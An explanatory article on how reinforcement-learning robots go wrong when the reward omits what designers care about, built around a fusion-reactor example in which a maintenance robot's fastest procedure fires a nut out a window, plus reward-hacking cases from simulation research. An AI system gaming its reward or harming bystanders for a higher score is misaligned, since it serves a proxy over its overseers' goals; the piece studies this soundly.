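# When a simulator's reward differs from the designer's goal: the fusion reactor example and industrial robots

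## The reactor example and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training procedure adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to make legged robots walk and mechanical hands grasp, and physicists have used it to control the hot ionised gas inside experimental fusion machines.

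A robot trained with a reward learns whatever behaviour raises that reward. If the reward leaves out something the designers care about, the robot can score very well and still do damage. In 2024, a commenter on a web forum gave a short example, about a fusion reactor, of how this could happen even if every prediction the robot relies on were correct.

### Agent, policy and reward

At each step, a robot that maintains a power station receives observations, such as camera images and gauge readings, and chooses an action, such as turning a valve. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In most current robots the policy is a neural network, and training makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, each of which makes actions that led to a good score slightly more likely.

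Much of this practice takes place in a simulator, a program that predicts the results of the robot's actions. A physical robot practises slowly, and any bad attempt may break something. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the task at once without that risk. When the policy scores well enough in the simulator, engineers copy it to the physical robot.

The reward signal is the number that the training program gives the agent at each step. What training makes as large as possible is a sum over the steps, usually with later rewards counting for less:

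G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With one-hour steps and γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received in ten hours is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, now. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. It also makes the agent favor earlier rewards, which matters for the example below.

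The designer's goal is separate from this mathematics. It is everything that the people who build or commission the robot want from it, including what they never wrote down. The owner of a power station wants electricity, but also wants the staff unhurt, the neighbours undisturbed and the machine still in good condition in twenty years, and would think most of these too obvious to mention. A training program cannot compute a reward from all of this, so it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the megawatt-hours the station delivers.

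A proxy does harm only where it ranks outcomes differently from the goal. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, so the same policy is still best. If the proxy ranks outcome A above outcome B but the designer prefers B, the reward is misspecified, and an agent that can reach both will learn to bring about A.

### The nut and the window

The reactor example comes from an exchange of comments around February 2024 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The example's author appears to be Donald Hobson, because his main opponent in the exchange addresses him by name in a later reply. Hobson's forum profile lists a Cambridge master's degree in mathematics.

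The discussion started from a proposal for constraining a powerful AI system. Its designers would describe a fusion plant as a box that takes in water and gives out helium and electricity, and the system would look for actions that make part of the world behave like that box. A commenter objected that a battery and a leaking helium balloon together also give out electricity and helium. The commenter added that a limit on leaked radiation would not cover toxic chemicals, waste heat or interference from the magnets, which would each need a separate limit.

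Another participant described a more realistic machine. Its neural network would first learn from recordings of human workers, then practise in a simulator through reinforcement learning until it usually succeeded. The participant argued that such a robot would use explosives only if the recordings included demolition work or the simulator rewarded using them.

Hobson's reply addressed that last condition. He assumed that the simulator matches reality. The robot's reward depends on two checks: whether the reactor works, and whether it leaks radiation. The fastest maintenance procedure the robot finds involves breaking open a vacuum chamber, which happens to act as a vacuum cannon and fires a small nut out of the window at the speed of a bullet. The simulator predicts the nut's flight correctly, so a better simulator would not help. A person who reads the plan beforehand finds only a line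 such as "open vacuum valve 6".

The robot gains from the open chamber because it gets the reactor running sooner. The reward does not favour firing the nut; that is a by-product, and neither check registers it. The same comment also raises much larger harms, including self-replicating nanomachines and a pure fusion bomb that releases no radioactive material, "only" very hot helium. The nut is the better test case because it requires only ordinary planning.

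Hobson implicitly assumed a robot whose behaviour comes mainly from reinforcement learning. When the other participant stressed how much the proposed machine would copy from people, Hobson agreed that imitation makes a robot a fair amount safer, but said it also leaves the robot only about as clever as the people it copies. A policy that differs only slightly from human habits will seldom discover a procedure that no technician would use.

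In a 2025 argument with a different opponent, Hobson returned to the theme by imagining a computer that runs the laws of quantum field theory and lets its users put a virtual camera anywhere in the simulated world. He wrote that users would still miss subtle and indirect bad effects because nobody can watch all of a world that size. That argument is about people overlooking a harm. In the reactor example, the harm would go uncorrected even if the simulator recorded it in perfect detail, because the training program computes its reward from two other quantities.

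### How fast the nut could go

When somebody opens a vacuum chamber, air rushes in and carries a loose nut beside the opening with it. The atmosphere presses on every square centimetre of the outside with a force of about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, and almost nothing inside presses back. The nut can leave the building only if the plant has a straight evacuated pipe pointing at the window, with an opening that lets air in behind the nut and a cover at the far end light enough for the nut to break. If the nut instead emerges into a wide chamber, the air spreads out behind it, the push fades and the nut hits the opposite wall.

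Physics lecturers build the pipe version on purpose. Harvard's *Vacuum Cannon* is a clear plastic pipe 8 feet (2.4 m) long, with a ping-pong ball inside and a thin plastic film over each end. A pump removes the air, and the lecturer punctures one of the films with a knife. The ball leaves at 308 metres per second, give or take 20, with enough energy to pass through three drinks cans. UC Berkeley's *Vacuum Cannon* is half as long and reaches up to 287 metres per second.

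A simple calculation gives an upper limit for the nut. Air at pressure p pushes on the cross-section A of the pipe over its length L, so it can do work of at most pAL. If all of that work goes into a projectile of mass m, the speed is

v = √(2pAL / m).

Suppose the nut weighs 1.2 grams, about the weight of a standard 5 mm steel nut, and travels 2 metres along a pipe with a bore of 8 mm. One atmosphere of pressure on that cross-section exerts a force of about 5 newtons. Over 2 metres the force does about 10 joules of work, and the nut leaves the pipe at 130 metres per second after about 0.03 seconds.

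The true figure would be lower because air would leak around the hexagonal nut and through its hole, the nut would rub against the pipe wall, and some of the energy would go into accelerating the air. This last effect is large for the Harvard ping-pong ball. The same formula gives the ball a speed of about 480 metres per second, about 50% more than was measured, and the air that fills the pipe behind it weighs nearly 4 grams, compared with 2.7 grams for the ball. The air behind the nut would weigh only about an eighth of a gram, so leakage and friction matter more for the nut.

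So the nut is slower than a bullet and carries less energy. UC Berkeley compares the energy of its ping-pong ball with that of a shot from a .22 calibre handgun, and at 287 metres per second the ball carries about 110 joules. The nut has less than a tenth of that energy and less than half the ball's speed. It is closer to a pellet from an air rifle, which needs no licence in England if its pellets carry no more than about 16 joules. Speed grows only with the square root of the pipe's length, so the same nut would need more than 10 metres of pipe to reach 300 metres per second, even with no losses.

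Supersonic speeds take special equipment. In Purdue University's *Supersonic pingpong bazooka blasts balls at Mach 1.23* (2013), the engineer Mark French presents a cannon far more powerful than the usual vacuum tubes. Inside Science reports that it fires balls at 919 miles an hour, about 410 metres per second, using an hourglass-shaped nozzle like those in jet engines. No maintenance procedure would produce such a nozzle by chance, so Hobson's bullet is an exaggeration for any likely pipework. His argument does not depend on it, because a gram of steel with 10 joules of energy can destroy a passer-by's eye.

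### Where the hurry comes from

Read literally, the two checks don't reward the robot for finishing sooner. Suppose the training program gives a reward only at the end of the job, with 1 point if the reactor works and a deduction of 100 if the instruments find a leak. The ordinary procedure and the dangerous one both end with a working reactor and no leak, so both score 1. Training then favors neither, and the policy the robot learns depends on accidents such as which procedure it happened to try first. This doesn't protect the passer-by, but it is a weaker result than the one Hobson described, in which the dangerous procedure scores higher.

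The dangerous procedure can score higher only if the reward depends on time, and the discount factor in the standard formula is one way to make it do so. Suppose the ordinary procedure takes 10 hours and the dangerous one takes 6. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the same final point is worth 0.904 after 10 hours and 0.941 after 6. The designer may have chosen the discount factor for purely mathematical reasons, without intending to reward speed.

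The timing of the checks can also penalize repairs. If the training program runs the first check every hour and gives a point for each hour in which the reactor works, each hour of repair means one less point. A commercial operator would probably go further and reward the electricity itself, because lost output makes maintenance expensive.

### The choice in numbers

Let the reactor deliver 100 megawatts, and let the reward over a period of 100 hours be

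R = E − λL,

where E is the energy delivered in megawatt-hours, L is the amount of radiation that leaks, and λ is a weight that the designer sets as high as seems prudent. The figures that follow are illustrative.

| | Ordinary procedure | Dangerous procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours out of service | 10 | 6 |
| Energy delivered in 100 hours | 9,000 MWh | 9,400 MWh |
| Radiation leaked | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 9,000 | 9,400 |
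| Chance that the nut injures someone | 0 | 1% |

The dangerous procedure scores 400 higher than the other. A designer who responds to safety concerns by raising λ, which makes the leakage penalty more severe, doesn't change this ranking, because both procedures have zero leakage and therefore zero penalty at any λ. Only a reward term that differs between the two columns can change the ranking, and the reward does not include the last row of the table.

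A saving of four hours is plausible for a large chamber. Air enters a hole 8 mm wide at about 10 litres a second, so a chamber of 100 cubic metres takes between three and four hours to fill. The same chamber fills in about two minutes through an opening 80 mm wide. Technicians let the air in slowly to protect thin windows and delicate instruments from the shock. If a robot's reward counts time but not damage to the windows or instruments, the reward favours letting the air in quickly.

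Training would find the shortcut gradually. Suppose that at first the robot opens the chamber early in one simulated run out of a hundred, more or less at random. The average score is then 9,004. A common family of training methods compares each run's score with that average. The shortcut run scores 396 above it and the ordinary runs score 4 below, so the next adjustment makes early opening somewhat more likely. After many rounds, nearly every run uses the shortcut. The simulator computes the path of the nut in every run, but these comparisons don't use it.

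The obvious repair is a penalty for injuries:

R = E − λL − κN,

where N is the number of people hurt and κ the penalty for each. With a 1% chance of one injury, the dangerous procedure loses 0.01κ on average. That loss outweighs the gain of 400 only if κ is greater than 40,000 megawatt-hours per injury, the plant's full output for nearly seventeen days. At an assumed price of $50 a megawatt-hour it comes to $2 million. A designer who picked a smaller number, perhaps because 10,000 looked large beside a typical reward of 9,000, would still get the dangerous procedure.

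A penalty of this kind lets the robot trade the risk of injury against energy. With κ at 100,000, the robot still takes the shortcut whenever the chance of an injury is below 0.4%, and if the shortcut saved eight hours, it would accept twice that risk. Whether this is wrong depends on the designer's goal. Every industrial plant runs some small risk of hurting people, and an owner may well accept a one-in-a-million chance of an injury for 400 megawatt-hours, but almost nobody would accept a 1% chance.

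The penalty also has to show up during training. With κ at 50,000, which is enough to reverse the ranking on average, about 99 of every hundred runs with the shortcut score 9,400 and one scores minus 40,600. A robot that has tried the shortcut fifty times has a 60% chance of never having had the accident, and until it does, the shortcut looks better on every run. A simulator that produces many thousands of runs can easily reveal a 1% risk, but rarer accidents take more runs to show up.

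Someone must first think of flying objects, or at least of injuries, and give the training program a way to count them. If the simulated world ends at the outer wall, it contains no passers-by, and N is always zero. The injury term also doesn't penalize the robot for breaking a neighbour's greenhouse. Theorems about omitted attributes address whether such gaps matter in general or only in examples constructed to contain one.

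### Which chamber the robot opens

In the table, neither procedure leaks radiation, which is probably unrealistic for the main vessel of a fusion power plant. Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about twelve years, and some of it soaks into the vessel walls. Fast neutrons from the fusion reactions make the wall materials radioactive too, and the plasma slowly wears away the inner surface, producing fine dust.

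Safety engineers for fusion plants therefore study loss-of-vacuum accidents, in which a breach lets air into the vessel. At first, air flows in through the breach at close to the speed of sound and stirs up the dust, but little escapes. Once the pressure inside matches the pressure outside, the hot walls warm the air, which expands, and some of it flows back out, carrying tritium and dust. If there are two openings at different heights, warm air can leave through the upper one while cool air enters through the lower one, and this exchange continues as long as the walls stay hot.

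A robot that broke open such a vessel would very likely fail the second of the two checks. A large enough λ would then rule the procedure out, which would incidentally protect the passer-by from a flying nut. The result depends largely on where the radiation monitors are. If they measure only what crosses the site boundary, a release caught by the building's filters would not count as a leak. But rooms that might contain airborne tritium are usually kept slightly below atmospheric pressure so that air leaks inward, and they do not have ordinary windows that a nut could fly through.

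The main vessel is also an awkward choice because opening it causes a long delay. Its inner walls take up water vapour from room air, and operators then have to heat the vessel and pump it out, often for days, before it can hold a clean plasma again. If the simulator included this delay, the reward for output would be enough to teach the robot to keep the vessel shut.

The example therefore works best with a minor chamber that never held fuel and needs no long cleaning. This could be the vacuum jacket around a pipe that carries liquid helium to the superconducting magnets. The jacket keeps heat out of the pipe, like the double wall of a thermos flask. The magnets cannot run without helium, so a fault in the jacket stops the whole plant. If the robot lets the pipe warm up before it starts work, opening the jacket releases no tritium or activated dust that would set off a monitor. The narrow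 line through which the pumps empty the jacket could serve as the barrel.

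## A wrong simulator and a wrong reward are different faults

A robot that practises in a simulator can go wrong because the simulator predicts events that would not happen in reality, or because the reward is high for events that nobody wanted. Engineers have to repair the first fault in the simulator and the second in the reward. In the reactor example, only the reward is faulty.

### Definitions and the four combinations

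Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the physical system moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a, and let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the simulator's probability for the same move. A sim-to-real gap exists wherever P̂ differs from P. Every practical simulator has such gaps. Most are harmless, but a gap damages training when it changes which policy scores best.

A reward is misspecified when it ranks two outcomes differently than the designer does, or scores them equally when the designer prefers one. This fault doesn't involve the simulator, and anyone with the reward formula and a description of the outcomes can check for it on paper.

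Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward in the simulator, J(π, P̂, R), where R is the reward. On the physical machine, the same policy's expected total reward is J(π, P, R). If the first value is higher than the second, the cause is a sim-to-real gap. If both are high but the policy serves the designer's goal poorly, the fault is in R.

Take a robot that presses steel bearings into aluminium housings. The factory wants each bearing fully seated and each housing undamaged. The four combinations look like this:

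| Simulator | Reward | What the robot learns | Score in the simulator | Score on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right: seated bearings, minus a large penalty for cracks | To press straight and gently | High | High |
| Wrong: the bearing can slide through the housing wall | Right | To push at an angle, which jams the real bearing | High | Low |
| Right | Wrong: seated bearings only | To ram the bearing home, which cracks some housings | High | High |
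| Wrong | Wrong | To ram the bearing through the wall, which jams it and cracks the housing | High | Low |

In the last row, the engineers notice the jam first. If they correct the simulated contacts and retrain the robot, it stops jamming and its score on the machine rises, but it now cracks housings as the robot in the third row does.

### Why a perfect simulator leaves the plan in first place

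Hobson granted his opponent a flawless simulator. Training selects the plan with the highest simulated reward, which depends on the reactor's output and on leaked radiation. A perfect simulator predicts both correctly, along with the flight of the nut. The plan that breaks open the vacuum chamber therefore keeps the same reward and rank as before.

Describe each outcome by a pair (x, n), where x is everything the reward depends on and n is everything else. Then R(x, n) = R(x). Correcting the simulator's prediction of n leaves every plan's reward unchanged, so only a correction to x can change how the plans rank. For the same reason, a robot trained in a crude simulator with no nut in it would also learn to open the chamber.

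One objection is that x and n are connected in the real world. If the nut hit a transformer outside, the plant would deliver less electricity, and a perfect simulator would predict the loss. An injured passer-by might also lead inspectors to shut the plant. If the simulator covered people, inspectors and the following months, the plan would receive a lower reward even if the reward had no term for injuries.

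This helps only if the lost output is large enough. In the earlier illustration, the shortcut stopped increasing the reward only when an injury subtracted more than nearly seventeen days of full output. The shutdown would therefore have to last longer than that, and the reward would have to cover the whole period. Over the illustration's 100 hours, even a complete loss of output reduces the total by only 94 megawatt-hours on average. So the argument holds for harms that don't affect the rewarded quantities, or that affect them too little or too late.

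A more accurate simulator can even introduce the problem. Suppose a crude simulator assigns every chamber the same filling time, however wide the opening. Breaking the chamber open then saves no time, so training doesn't favor it. With a more accurate model of air flow, a wider opening fills the chamber faster, and the dangerous plan earns the highest reward.

### What a trial on the real machine separates

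If engineers run the trained policy on the physical machine and compute the same reward from measurements there, a policy that depends on false physics will receive much less reward than it did in the simulator. A policy that exploits a bad reward will receive about the same amount, because the events that produced the reward will happen again, along with the damage.

A large drop in score therefore suggests that the simulator is inaccurate. If the two scores agree, the simulator was accurate enough for this policy, but the agreement is no evidence that the reward is right. In the table, the careful robot and the one that cracks housings both pass. To check the reward, someone has to inspect the housings or, in the reactor's case, look for harm outside the building, where the trial itself could injure them.

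### Exploits of false physics

Researchers knew of both faults long before today's robots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who breed programs and simulated creatures through copying, random variation and selection. Selection is based on a score called the fitness function, which serves as the reward. Badly chosen scores appear under "misspecified fitness functions" and exploited bugs under "unintended debugging".

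Karl Sims met both faults in his work on virtual creatures in the 1990s. To breed walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault. More accurate physics would not have helped, because a real tower also gains speed as it falls. Sims had to let each creature settle before he measured its movement.

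His swimmers instead exploited errors in the simulator. It calculated motion with a simple method whose errors build up when parts move fast, so creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy with no physical source and shot through the water. No real swimmer could do this, and the solution was to fix the simulator.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. He almost immediately got solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress. Rewarding low stress was sensible, but the simulation miscalculated the stress, and the software would have been disastrous on a real ship.

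The two faults are harder to tell apart when a physics model computes the score. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms on the same point. Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function, but judged by a laboratory trial it would be a simulator fault, because real atoms cannot be arranged that way.

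Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. They think a badly chosen score is probably the most common cause.

In *IndustReal*, a project of NVIDIA and four universities, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in simulation to put pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance, gears onto shafts and electrical plugs into sockets. Simulators that run fast enough for reinforcement learning let solid parts overlap slightly, so an agent can learn to push a peg partly through the wall of its hole.

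After each simulated attempt, the training program takes 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the greatest depth d to which any of them has sunk into the material around the hole. If d exceeds 1 mm, the program leaves the attempt's reward out of the update. Otherwise it multiplies the total reward by

1 − tanh(d / ε),

where ε is a fixed length. The factor is 1 when nothing overlaps and falls towards 0 as the overlap deepens.

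Tang and colleagues compared four versions of the training in simulation, with 5,000 test attempts for each. Training with no correction, with only the cut-off or with only the multiplier gave success rates below 40%. Training with both gave 84.9% to 87.6%, depending on how much overlap an attempt could have and still count as a success.

The comparison is weaker evidence of cheating than it first appears. If the uncorrected policy had learned to push pegs through walls reliably, it would have scored well when successes counted regardless of overlap, but it stayed below 40% there too. The false contacts seem to have disrupted learning more than they taught the policy to cheat.

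On the physical robot, the corrected policies fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 attempts. The failures came mostly from parts slipping in the gripper and pegs wedging in their holes. Friction in the robot's joints, which the simulator left out, also made the arm stop short of its targets until the team changed how the robot adds up successive commands. No policy exploited these gaps between the simulator and the physical robot, because they brought no extra simulated reward.

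The correction in *IndustReal* changes the reward to make up for errors in the simulated physics, but it doesn't make the reward match what a manufacturer wants any more closely. A policy that scratches the hole with the peg still earns the full reward if the two parts don't overlap in the simulation.

### A safety test that went wrong through its reward

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) write that reward hacking can come from simplifications or bugs in the simulator, or from a difference between the reward as written and the reward as intended. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for both faults. In the paper's own case, the reward was faulty.

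The team wanted to find dangerous flaws in a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. They connected its controller to a simulator and trained a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. In most set-ups, the robot also had a laser scanner that triggers an emergency stop when somebody comes too close. At each step, the pedestrian received between 100 and 200 points for a collision. While the robot was moving without touching anyone, the pedestrian received e^(−d) points, where d is the distance to the robot. The team intended this small reward to guide the search towards dangerous situations.

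In many runs the pedestrian learned to collect the small rewards instead. It stepped in front of the robot, triggered the emergency stop, moved away until the robot restarted, and repeated this up to the 30-second limit. A collision gives a far larger reward than any single near miss, but it ends the run and is harder to find.

This behavior doesn't depend on false physics. A real person could presumably do the same to a real robot, and a more accurate simulator would still have rewarded the behavior. Huck and colleagues first ended any run in which the pedestrian lingered in the scanner's field, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. They then changed the reward to count only the most dangerous moment of each run. After this change, they found no more reward hacking, and computing time fell by 19% to 61%. The new version found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test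 configurations, compared with 19 for the old one.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Programmers wrote the simulators described so far by hand. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that engineers train on recordings of a robot to predict what the robot's cameras or other sensors will register after a given action.

Hobson's opponent in the LessWrong exchange argued that this kind of simulator cannot drift from reality because every prediction starts from the present camera frame. That is a fair point about predicting one frame ahead on a working robot, since old errors don't carry over. But a policy in training tries actions that no robot has taken, so after the first step the simulator has no real frame to start from and has to continue from its own predictions.

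*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator of a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, in which policies practise for 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, at a time. Simulators that Singh trained only on one-step predictions were more accurate one step ahead than simulators trained on their own longer predictions, but their error at two seconds was 2.6 times as large. When Singh set the smallest 30% of the network's internal weights to zero, the simulators kept 90% of their skill one step ahead but only 39% at two seconds.

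Restarting more often from recorded frames helps somewhat. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned video simulator and started some practice runs from frames recorded shortly before a typical failure. The average success rate on two sets of tasks was 82.5% with these restarts and 79.7% without them.

Hobson's reply to his opponent raised a different problem, which is that the simulator's predictions can leave out information people need to judge a plan. If the training data contain no Geiger counter readings, the predictions contain none either. The network may track radiation internally, but it doesn't output a reading. He added that if a plan begins by putting buckets over the cameras, the simulator will predict images of the inside of a bucket, so nobody can judge the rest of the plan.

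In this case, the fault in the simulator causes the fault in the reward. A reward that penalises leaked radiation needs a figure for the leak, and a simulator trained only on camera images cannot provide one. The reward therefore omits the leak, even though the designer knows it should be penalised.

Engineers can add sensors. *ViTacWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator that predicts touch as well as images. Across 600 pairs of real and simulated attempts, the simulated and real success rates differed by 12 percentage points on average. But engineers add sensors for quantities they already have in mind, so this doesn't help with hazards they haven't thought of.

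Rare events cause similar trouble even when a sensor could record them. The recording released with the ANYmal simulator covers 200 seconds of walking, and the robot never falls in it. A separate network predicts falls during practice, so that network's output alone determines whether the simulated robot falls.

Recordings of robots also tend to show them succeeding. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, ran them to find the ones that failed, and tested released learned simulators on those failed sequences. On one set of 484 failures, a simulator scored 79% as more likely to succeed than fail, meaning above 0.5 on its own scale. If the training data show only one action in each situation, a network can fit them without learning what a different action would have done.

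Xu and colleagues then trained the simulator further on altered sequences, both failed and successful, and the share fell to 30%. The repaired simulator also wrongly rejected 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% for a simulator given the same amount of extra training on the original data. On a physical arm, two repaired simulators made success-like predictions for 10 and 12 of 30 failures, compared with 27 of 30 for one given extra training only on successes.

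Other teams found the same bias towards success. The baseline simulator in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality.

### Training a policy inside a learned simulator

This kind of optimism matters more once training starts to select for it. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls it model exploitation when a policy adapts to flaws in its simulator instead of to its real surroundings. A common precaution is to keep the imagined runs short, so that errors have less time to grow.

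*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) traces failures to a flaw in a learned simulator. When a gripper closed beside a cube and missed it, the simulator predicted that the cube would "magically" attach itself to the arm. A better search for plans could not fix this, because the search was already finding plans that scored highly in the simulator. The researchers ran the trained planner, recorded its failures, retrained the simulator on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one simulator after up to two such rounds, and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another.

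As Jiang and colleagues trained their policy in the learned simulator, its success rate there kept rising, but its success rate in the test environment lagged behind. The test environment was LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks that is itself a hand-written simulator. After they updated the learned simulator with new recordings collected using the improved policy, the two success rates moved closer together.

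Recordings from the improved policy helped more than extra recordings from the original one. With 1,500 recordings from the original policy, average success was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more from the same policy raised it only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. A learned simulator is most reliable near the behaviour in its recordings, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour.

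*DexWAC* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from practice in a learned simulator, from 65.50% to 67.75%, on tasks for a dexterous robot hand. The researchers had only 50 recorded attempts per task. They suggest as an explanation that the policy increasingly exploited errors in the simulator's predictions, but they did not measure this separately.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a remedy close to the one in *IndustReal*. A second network estimates how unreliable each short piece of predicted video is, with a score H between 0 and 1, and the training program reduces the reward accordingly:

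R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, for example, the policy receives 85% of the original reward. Average success in LIBERO rose from 48.7% before this training to 63.7% after it. A version of Jiang and colleagues' method without the updated simulator reached 60.9%. On a physical humanoid robot, the three policies succeeded in 27, 32 and 29 of 40 attempts respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. The best α varied between sets of tasks. H is itself a proxy, built from measures such as image quality and consistent depth, so a prediction can look clean and still be physically wrong.

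In Singh's audit, simulators with smaller errors often did not yield better policies. Singh trained 18 copies of the released ANYmal simulator a little further on data from a physics model of the robot. All 18 then predicted the physics model's behavior more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. Singh built the physics model by hand and used no real robot, so the result may not carry over to hardware. Still, it suggests that average accuracy on recorded movements is a poor guide to accuracy on the movements a policy will try.

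Learned simulators can still be useful. *World4RL* (2025) reports average success of 93.3% on six tasks with a physical arm, after training in a learned simulator with no further trials on the robot during that stage. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a learned simulator did better on three of four real-robot tasks than policies trained in a hand-written one. The method of Jiang and colleagues raised success on one physical arm from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise arm from 15.5% to 28.9%. Success also seems to depend on how closely the simulator follows the robot's actions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a simulator adjusted to follow them more closely led to success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than a comparison simulator on four real tasks, with 25 trials each.

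Retraining on new recordings works in these experiments because a false prediction eventually leads to a failed task. The cube stays on the table, someone labels the attempt a failure, and the next simulator predicts the miss. But a maintenance robot that restarts the reactor and fires a nut out of the window has completed its task, so its recording is added to the training data as a success. If a camera caught the nut, the next simulator may predict its flight more accurately, but the robot will still earn the full reward for opening the chamber.

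## What happens to the things a reward leaves out

The maintenance robot keeps its full reward because its reward formula includes nothing about people outside the window. Their safety is an omitted attribute, which means the designer cares about it but the reward doesn't depend on it. Every reward omits something, and many omissions do no harm. For example, a robot that welds car bodies gets no reward for keeping the car park tidy, but its work leaves the car park unchanged. An omission becomes dangerous when the robot can get more reward by using up what was omitted.

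### Literal wishes

Warnings about this are older than reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

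Wiener also described something close to training in a simulator. A machine that learns to fight a push-button war cannot practise on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, he wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

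*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a thought experiment to show why it is hard to be sure that a reward leaves out nothing important. A man in a wheelchair has a device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets the outcome he specifies. His mother is trapped in a burning building. He cannot describe a rescue to the device, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

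Each patch to the reward rules out one bad plan and leaves the others available. A comment in the LessWrong thread about the reactor, *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, similarly argues that keeping a robot from doing a job badly requires ruling out every insane plan, whereas a person doing the job needs to find only one sane plan. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

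That conclusion goes further than the story supports. The pump works by discarding futures, so events that were already likely without it keep an advantage. Suppose that without the pump, a rescuer would reach the mother one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million. A pump that keeps explosions 99 times as often as rescues would produce about a thousand rescues for every explosion. An explosion becomes the likely outcome only if the user sets the pump to favour distance much more steeply.

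In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the story to mean that a very intelligent machine could not understand or predict what people want. He wrote that the story is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer has to get a machine to value. The reactor example separates prediction from reward in the same way.

Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

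The word "often" hides a missing condition in the argument. An optimiser gains nothing by moving a variable that has no effect on the objective, so the variable may stay put or drift. It goes to an extreme only if moving it lets one of the k rewarded variables improve. An early objection in the reactor thread, that the proposed specification has "no checks on the other outputs", has the same gap. A missing check does harm only if something pushes the unchecked output in a bad direction.

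### A world with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case where everything the designer cares about draws on the same limited resources, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the designer cares about. The true value U(s) is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Two limits apply. A cost function C, which is also continuous and rises with every attribute, must not exceed zero:

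C(s) ≤ 0.

Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall, sᵢ ≥ bᵢ. A state that respects both limits is feasible.

The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and increases with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as the limits allow. If the proxy has no highest value, it grows without end. The designer knows nothing else about the route the robot will take.

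Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these attributes is a number, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. When the proxy contained only two of the attributes, true value ended below its starting level, regardless of which two were chosen.

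A reactor with three attributes needs only slightly simpler arithmetic. Let x be output, y containment and z bystander safety, each at least 0, with

x² + y² + z² ≤ 100.

The true value is x + y + z, and the robot's reward is x + y. The units are invented, and the budget of 100 stands for staff time, money and hours of shutdown. Each attribute uses an amount of the budget equal to its square, so each further point uses more than the last. Raising an attribute from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

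| | Output | Containment | Bystander safety | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A good start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Spare budget spent, safety untouched | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 12.25 | 17.25 |
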